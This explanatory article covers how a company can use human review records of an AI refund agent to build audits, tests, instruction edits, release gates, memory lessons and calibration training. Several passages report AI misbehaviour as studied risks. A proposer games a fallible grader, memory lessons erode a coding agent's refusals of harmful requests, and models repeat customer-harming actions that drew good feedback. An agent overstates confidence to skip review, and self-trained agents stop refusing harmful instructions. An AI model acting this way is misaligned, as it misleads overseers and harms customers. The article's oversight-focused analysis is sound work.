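False alarms matter a lot because most refunds are fine. The volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' linked display caught 76% of the forbidden actions and refused 14% of the permitted ones. If the refund reviewers were equally error-prone, a finding of 18% would mean a true error rate of only 6%. With the 44% detection and 10% false alarms in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the same finding would mean 24%. Those tasks were very different from checking a ledger, so neither figure is a forecast for refunds. But a company that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy could be wrong by much more than its interval's margin of 6 points.

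### Adding a model's scores

A larger audit would narrow that interval, but people would have to read more cases. *Prediction-powered inference* can also narrow it by combining a few human labels with a model's predictions for many cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues and cites a growing number of uses in AI evaluation.

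The agent's own confidence can't help here, because it was 95% for every unflagged refund. Suppose instead that a separate model reads all 900 unflagged cases and marks 15% as wrong. In the 100 that people audited, the model marked 14 as wrong and the reviewers marked 12. The model therefore overstated the error rate by 2 points in the audit, and the company subtracts the same amount from its overall figure:

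15% + (12% − 14%) = 13%

The model doesn't need to be accurate on average, because the audit measures and removes its bias, but it must agree with reviewers about individual cases to make the estimate more precise. Suppose both marked the same 9 cases as wrong, the reviewers marked 3 others, and the model marked 5 others. Adding the model's marks to the human labels would then lower the standard error for the unflagged group from 3.2 points to 2.8. If the model's marks were unrelated to the reviewers', adding them would raise the standard error to 4.8.

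A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this problem by adjusting how much weight *w* the model gets:

estimate = reviewers' rate in the audit + *w* × (model's rate in all cases − model's rate in the audit)

With *w* = 0, the company ignores the model, and with *w* = 1, it gets the first formula. The best weight is approximately the covariance between the model's and the reviewers' marks divided by the variance of the model's marks, or 0.61. With this weight, the estimate for the unflagged cases becomes 12.6% and its standard error falls to 2.5 points, as if people had audited about 173 cases instead of 100. After the correction for missed errors, the overall error rate is about 21%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 25%.

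The saving is modest. Another 73 audits would cost $292, while scoring all 900 cases with the model would cost $207 if each case cost $0.23, as in Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary code reviews. The method saves more when human reviews are more expensive or the model agrees more closely with people.

Most versions of the method also assume that the company doesn't use earlier results to choose which cases people will label. If it audits more of the kinds of refund that produced errors yesterday, it needs one of the newer versions designed for that.

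The human labels must also be independent of the model's. If reviewers see the model's marks first and drift towards them, the measured difference between the two shrinks, and so does the calculated margin of error. If reviewers copy every mark, the correction is zero, and the company reports the model's own 15% with no apparent uncertainty. The company can avoid this by using the verdicts its reviewers locked in before they saw any model's assessment.

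## Using the results in tests, instructions, memory and training

The reviewer's decision on case 417 resolves the problem for one customer, but version 14 of the agent will keep reporting pending payments as paid until the company uses the record to change something.

The more customers a wrong verdict could affect, the more checking a record needs before a component acts on it.

| Component | Fields it reads | What a record needs first | How to undo a mistake |
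|---|---|---|---|
| Payments queue | Decision, ledger entry, unresolved items | One reviewer's verdict, given before payment if the sum is large | Send a second message; recover the money if possible |
| Release gate | Task, versions, evidence, correction | A settled verdict, and a trial showing that a correct answer passes | Retire the test and reconsider any release it blocked |
| Instructions | Error type, first wrong step, correction, note | Several similar records, a pass at the release gate and a person's approval | Restore the previous version |
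| Memory | Verdict, correction, versions | A settled verdict, and a limit on which cases the lesson covers | Delete the lesson and recheck the cases where the agent used it |
| Training | Probability of success, verdict, evidence | Settled verdicts on a known sample, without the planted errors | Return to the earlier model, since removing one lesson is hard |

### From a correction to a test

To turn case 417 into a test, the company sets up an order with an $80 refund due. The payment tool returns "accepted", but the ledger stays at "pending". The agent passes if it sends exactly one payment request and tells the customer that the payment is pending. The company should also add a second version in which the ledger shows a completed payment and the agent has to say so, because otherwise an agent could pass by calling every payment pending.

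In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) automate this step for an agent that audits mortgage application documents at BMO Financial Group, a bank. A model converts reviewers' notes and overrides into cases, each pairing a description of the failure with a task that software can run and mark. Its instructions are to take every marking criterion from the reviewer's note, and to skip the note if it can't work out the right answer. The agent under test doesn't see the description, which would reveal the answer.

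Some comments can't become tests because they are general advice. When a company first installs the system, another model checks whether each piece of old feedback describes a situation that a fresh agent could attempt and clearly pass or fail. If it doesn't, the model attaches the feedback to the relevant instructions as background. Only about 3% of the bank's feedback was handled this way.

The bank's reviewers wrote ordinary notes, and a model added the structure later. This gives companies less reason to make reviewers fill in a long form, as long as the notes contain the right answer. The informal comment on case 417 had no correction, so a model converting it might have to skip it. A company that relied on free-form comments would need to count how many were skipped for this reason.

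### Changing the instructions

ESCROW edits the written procedures that the agent follows, without changing the model. Several copies of a model each read a different batch of cases and propose edits. The system drops edits to any procedure that fewer than 40% of the copies proposed changing, so one odd case is unlikely to lead to a new rule for all cases. A model merges the remaining edits and rewrites the procedures, and the agent runs the cases again.

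A batch of records like case 417 might lead the company to add this sentence to the refund agent's instructions: "Report a refund as paid only if the ledger shows a completed payment." The company calls the revised text "instructions 7" and the agent that uses it "version 15."

Before Shu and colleagues' system accepts a change, the new procedures have to meet this condition in every category of case:

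new pass rate ≥ (1 − *ε*) × original pass rate

The default tolerance *ε* is 5%. A separate floor for each category catches harm that an overall score would hide. Suppose instructions 7 raised the share of small refunds that the agent gets right from 80% to 84% but lowered the share of large ones from 80% to 60%. The overall rate would rise to 81.6% because only a tenth of refunds are large. But if an error costs $25 on a small refund and $275 on a large one, the company would save $900 a week on small refunds and lose $5,500 a week on large ones.

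The comparison is with the procedures at the start of the run, not with the latest edit. If each edit were compared only with the one before, a category could fall from 90% to 54% over ten edits that each lost 5% in relative terms. The floor resets at the start of each run, so small losses could still add up over several runs.

Shu and colleagues let the system learn from 210 cases and tested it on another 210. The cases fell into three categories: routine cases, cases where the agent had given values the documents didn't support, and edge cases the bank's policies didn't cover.

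| Procedures | Routine | Unsupported values | Edge cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the bank's policies | 59% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Written by a model from the policies | 66% | 4% | 0% | 23% |
| The same, edited by experts | 71% | 66% | 43% | 60% |
| The same, revised once from all the feedback | 74% | 71% | 51% | 66% |
| AutoSkill, an earlier automatic method | 79% | 80% | 54% | 71% |
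| ESCROW | 86% | 91% | 63% | 80% |

The measured gain is large. The lead over AutoSkill is unlikely to be luck, since ESCROW passed 28 cases that AutoSkill failed and failed 9 that AutoSkill passed. But a case counts as passed if the agent got it right in any of three attempts, and a customer usually gets one. On a single attempt, the lead over AutoSkill was larger, at 14 points instead of 9. The experts edited by intuition, without repeatedly rescoring their changes, so their 60% is weak evidence of how well people would do with the same tests.

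The evidence for the gate itself is weaker. In smaller runs that learned from 40 cases, the final pass rate was 76.2% with the 5% tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no effective gate. The differences between the first run and the other two are three and four cases out of 210. The gate rejected four of nine candidate changes in the run with the 5% tolerance. Each category had only about 13 learning cases, so losing one case could be enough for a change to be rejected, and some of the four may have been good changes rejected by chance.

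Keeping old cases as tests had a clearer benefit. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of real feedback, with 210 cases from each. One version of the system kept the cases it had solved and used them to evaluate later changes, while the other discarded them. After four rounds, the first passed 83.8% of all 840 cases and the second passed 70.0%. They scored about the same on the newest cases (85.2% and 84.3%), so keeping the old tests didn't noticeably hinder new fixes. On cases that neither version had learned from, their scores differed by 3 points, which could easily be chance.

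A growing collection of tests takes longer to run, so the system runs a sample and begins with old cases that depend on the procedure it has just changed. If a change breaks a share *α* of those cases, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one broken case is

1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*

If a tenth of the cases are broken, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. But including a broken case doesn't guarantee a rejection, because the gate allows a small fall.

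All of this comes from one private system, and the bank has not released its code or data. Shu and colleagues also tried the method on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. On its airline tasks, ESCROW scored 96% and AutoSkill 92%, a difference of one task out of 25.

### Correcting the output instead of the agent

A company can also leave the agent as it is and correct its output afterwards. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Google Cloud. An expert explains in ordinary language what the agent got wrong, and a model turns the explanation into a rule. For case 417, when the ledger shows "pending" and the message contains "paid", the rule might replace the sentence with one that calls the payment pending.

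Ordinary code then checks that the rule has a valid form and applies to the case in question. It also checks a sample of other cases for any that the rule would affect by accident. If it finds any, the model narrows the rule, up to three times. The expert then approves or rejects the result. The system backs up the existing rules before it adds a new one and keeps the agent's original output beside the corrected one, so a bad rule is easy to switch off.

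These checks do not guarantee that a rule is correct, although Omran and colleagues say they do. The code can show where a rule applies, but only the expert judges whether the correction is right. Even if a rule has no unintended effect on 100 sampled cases, it could still have one on about 3% of all cases, or 30 refunds a week. The paper presents a working program for processing invoices but does not report whether it reduces errors, so for now its benefits are claims based on its design.

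This kind of correction is quick and reversible, but the agent goes on making the mistake. If reviewers see only the corrected messages, the company will think the agent has improved, so the company should keep scoring the original output. Omran and colleagues suggest building a frequently used rule into the agent and then retiring the separate rule, although their program doesn't yet do this.

### How specific the direction has to be

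People can also direct an agent between rounds of work instead of only judging the result. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured what this adds. Their agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, spent ten rounds building a benchmark for research agents, and other models attempted each version. The benchmark was meant to be valid but hard, so lower scores were better. The agent could write only to its own folder for the current round, so it could not edit the human brief, the source material or the results of earlier rounds.

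A benchmark on faults that quietly spoil a model's training stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92 out of 100. The researchers then split the run into two copies. One continued without human input, and the other received three instructions from a person: give the models a job that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and mark the answers by testing how the repaired program behaves. On the best version from each copy, Muse Spark scored 64.2 with the instructions and 88.1 without them. A model that had taken no part in the process scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively.

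Vague direction achieved much less. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Muse Spark scored 84.4 when the person had stated the aim in one sentence, and 43.5 when the person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. Some of that gain may come from the material. Each score comes from a single run of ten tasks, but the pattern fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results on feedback. Telling the refund agent to "be more careful about payments" would probably do little, while "check the ledger before you write 'paid'" gives it a specific step to take.

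### Why the proposer should not be the grader

Suppose a model proposes ten changes to the refund agent, none of which makes any difference, and tests each on 100 cases. If the true success rate is 80%, each result has a standard error of 4 points. The best of the ten scores will exceed the true rate by about 6 points on average, through luck alone. If the model reports that score, it will seem to have found an improvement. Testing the winning change on 100 new cases removes this bias.

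New cases don't help if the judge makes predictable mistakes. A model judge that reads "accepted" as "paid" will mark confident messages as correct, and a proposer that tries enough wordings will find some that the judge passes. If the same model does both jobs, it will probably miss these mistakes. In Park and Choi's experiment, the evaluator that relied on the agent's own reports accepted every change, and more than half of them didn't help.

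*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) gives the same reason for a rule in Google's developer tools: a coding agent may propose a fix, but a separate service scores it. In the demonstration, a travel agent sometimes ignored changes that customers made mid-conversation. It often stored the new dates or hotel correctly but repeated the old ones in its message, much like the refund agent's "paid". The share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%, but there were only four such failures to begin with, and all the conversations were synthetic.

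The separation in that demonstration was also incomplete. The coding agent that proposed the fix had chosen the measures, written one of the scoring rubrics and arranged the test conversations. A separate service can miss problems that the rubric doesn't cover, even if it applies the rubric fairly.

Li and colleagues also had a second set of models attempt the benchmarks and never showed the agent those results, so it couldn't tailor its work to them. Quality checks also took priority over the scores. One version of the peer-review benchmark had the lowest score so far, but it failed a check of whether the tasks were feasible, so the agent had to build on an earlier version. However, Muse Spark was the proposer and one of the models that attempted the tasks, and it also marked the answers and judged quality, so the results from the models outside the process are better evidence.

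The test based on case 417 came from a reviewer's record, before anyone wrote instructions 7. To keep the two jobs apart, the refund company can show whoever writes the instructions some records like this one, but should withhold those that will decide the release.

### The release decision

A gate has to distinguish a real change in the agent from ordinary variation. To test theirs, Ren and Ahn randomly split the users of their business-analysis agent into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Both halves had used the same agent, so every alarm the gate raised was false.

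When Ren and Ahn treated each turn of a conversation as a separate observation, at least one measure raised an alarm in 98% of the splits. If turns and measures had all been independent, seven tests at this strictness would have raised at least one alarm in about 28% of the splits. But turns from the same user resemble each other, and a few heavy users can shift a rate if they land in the same half of a split. They therefore used the user as the unit of analysis and set the thresholds on half of the splits. On the remaining splits, the false-alarm rate was 4.5%.

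They then damaged the logs of half the users on purpose, for instance by blanking out answers, to find the smallest deterioration that the gate would catch 80% of the time:

| Measure | Usual level | False alarms, by turn | False alarms, by user | Smallest rise caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not delivered | 3.6% | 36% | 0.9% | 3.2 points |
| Long report not delivered | 8.0% | 30% | 0.3% | 9.7 points |
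| Time for a normal answer | 40 seconds | 63% | 0.9% | 46% |
| User repeats a request | 13.6% | 76% | 0.8% | 18.1 points |
| User repeats a request after a failure | 51.5% | 18% | 0.6% | 35.5 points |
| Agent names its operator unprompted | 1.6% | 34% | 0.7% | 2.1 points |
| Agent uses a template wrongly | 1.1% | 24% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Any of the seven | | 98% | 4.5% | |

The gate no longer raises false alarms, but it misses many real problems, so a pass is weak evidence that a new version does no harm. The share of undelivered answers would have to almost double, from 3.6% to 6.8%, before the gate caught the rise four times out of five. That estimate is based on 1,136 users and 8,537 turns, and the gate would catch less at a smaller company. The experiments also spread the damage at random over users, while real faults may cluster in one kind of request. They did not cover the quality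 of the answers, and the gate has not yet been used on a real release.

A narrow measure is much more sensitive than a broad one. Ren and Ahn choose a narrow measure in advance for each proposed fix. For example, they would judge a fix for very short requests by the failure rate on requests of one to five characters, which is now 7.3%. The refund company can do the same. Suppose 40 of its 200 weekly errors are false reports of payment, and version 15 eliminates them. The company gives version 15 to a random half of its customers for a week, and each version handles 500 refunds. Even if the company knew the truth about every refund, the overall error rates of 20% and 16% would differ by only 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance. But software that compares messages with the ledger would find about 20 false reports from version 14 and none from version 15.

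The release decision for version 15 might then go as follows. Version 15 passes the test based on case 417 and its twin, and no category of refund falls below its floor. It never pays twice in any test, and the company allows no exceptions to that rule. After a week with half the customers, the false reports have stopped, so the company gives version 15 to everyone. If the agent starts telling customers that refunds they have already received are pending, the company restores instructions 6 and uses the version numbers in the records to find the people who need a second message.

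### Lessons in memory

Wrong verdicts can easily enter a store of lessons for the agent to read, so the store needs the gate even though it is quicker to update than the agent's instructions. If the company saved the 28 flagged cases that its reviewers accepted as examples of good work, eight of them (29%) would teach a mistake because they contain errors the reviewers missed.

Lessons can also do harm when every verdict behind them is right. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, although the strategies were about fixing software, not ignoring safety. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison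 was with an agent that had no memory, so some of the drop in refusals may come from the longer prompt.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of actions and customer feedback in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of 2025 as memories. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it hurt the customer or the business. In the paper's simplest example, a service agent with a history of good ratings after refunds starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The researchers built these histories to expose the problem, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use. The result is still a good reason not to save a lesson just because a customer was pleased.

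The refund company should keep each lesson linked to the record it came from. If a second reviewer overturns the verdict in that record, software can then delete the lesson and list the cases in which the agent had read it. Those cases should be reviewed again, because the agent may have repeated the mistake and produced new records that seem to confirm the lesson. New lessons should also pass the release gate, with tests that include some requests the agent should refuse.

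### When the comments dry up

When the cycle works, reviewers have less to comment on. In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes a tool at Salesforce that writes instruction files for AI systems. An automated process looks for repeated comments by human reviewers and edits the tool's own instructions to prevent them. The process waits until people have merged at least 15 new files, then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines. It stops if any test result gets worse, and a person reviews the final edit.

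In six cycles, the process changed the instructions only twice, and three cycles stopped early because there was too little new material. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the tool had nearly run out of things to fix. That may be true, but the process also stops when people contribute fewer than 15 files, and reviewers comment less when they get tired or stop reading closely. Yu and colleagues found a similar fall in comments on code from AI agents and couldn't rule out either explanation.

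Later events partly support Sechdeva's reading. After the rules for the files changed, reviewers of five contributions complained about the same outdated advice, and the process corrected it without a planned update. These reviewers were evidently still paying attention. However, Salesforce's long-term aim is to accept such files without a human reviewer, which would leave no one to make the complaints that restarted the process.

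Salesforce uses the same method to improve an automated reviewer, which learns from the suggestions that people adopt or dispute. This should reduce pointless warnings, but it could also teach the reviewer not to report real problems that busy people tend to ignore.

When reviewers find fewer errors, the refund company can plant errors, as before, to check whether the agent has improved or the reviewers are paying less attention. If reviewers still catch 90% of the planted errors while finding fewer real ones, the agent has probably improved. The random audit also has to grow as errors become rarer. Finding ten errors to learn from takes about 75 audits at an error rate of 13.3%, but 250 at 4%, which is more than five weeks at 45 audits a week.

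### Training on the verdicts

The company could also train the agent to state honest probabilities. A common way to score them is the *Brier penalty*, the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

penalty = (*q* − *y*)²

If the true chance of success is *p*, the agent pays (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² otherwise. The expected penalty is

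*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The agent's answer doesn't affect the first part of the last expression. The second part is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest probability gives the lowest expected penalty. With a true chance of 0.6, an agent that says 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24. If it says 0.95, the second part adds 0.35², or 0.1225, and the expected penalty rises to 0.3625.

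In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A model that is right with probability *p*, and honestly reports *p*, has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so it also gains by getting more answers right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic penalty would be a bad replacement for the Brier penalty, although it also favours honesty. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model may do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of zero, for a total reward of zero. With natural logarithms, this would beat an honest attempt at any question where the model's chance of success was below about 65%. With the Brier penalty, an honest attempt never has a negative expected reward.

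Damani and colleagues report that their method greatly improved calibration on a range of question-answering tasks, including kinds not used in training, while accuracy stayed about the same. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. The new method also beat separate programs trained to assign confidence afterwards. The tests used questions with known answers, not long tasks with tools. Better calibration alone wouldn't help reviewers choose which cases to check, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* showed that training can also improve an agent's ranking of tasks.

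Reporting its true probability is the agent's best policy only if nothing else depends on the number. At the refund company, a high probability lets a case skip review, which may benefit the agent, perhaps because the company rewards fast completion. Reporting *t* when the true probability is *p* lowers the agent's expected reward by (*t* − *p*)², so an agent with a 0.6 chance of success gains by saying 0.95 if skipping review is worth more than 0.1225 to it. Smaller bonuses distort the cases near the threshold, because an agent offered a bonus *b* gains by overstating whenever *p* is below the threshold by less than √*b*. With a threshold of 91% and a bonus of only 0.01, the agent would gain by overstating every case with a true chance between 81% and 91%.

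The company might create this incentive even without offering a bonus. If it scores only the cases that people review, the agent can avoid the penalty by avoiding review. A 5% random audit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An agent that says 0.95 instead of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.05 × 0.3625, or about 0.02, instead of the 0.24 it would expect for saying 0.6. To restore the incentive to be honest, the company has to count each audited case 20 times, to account for the 19 that nobody read. It should also avoid rewarding the agent for needing fewer reviews.

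The result *y* must also be correct. If reviewers accept a tenth of the wrong refunds, an agent with a true chance of 0.6 gets the lowest penalty by reporting 0.64, the chance that a reviewer will approve. It can then do better by writing messages that mislead reviewers. For claims about payments, the company should take *y* from the ledger.

Training is the hardest of these changes to undo, and it can change behaviour unintentionally. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models made up themselves, and all of them became less safe. One agent that operates computers refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but did neither afterwards. The tests a retrained refund agent must pass before release should therefore include requests and traps unrelated to refunds, and the company should keep the old model ready to restore.
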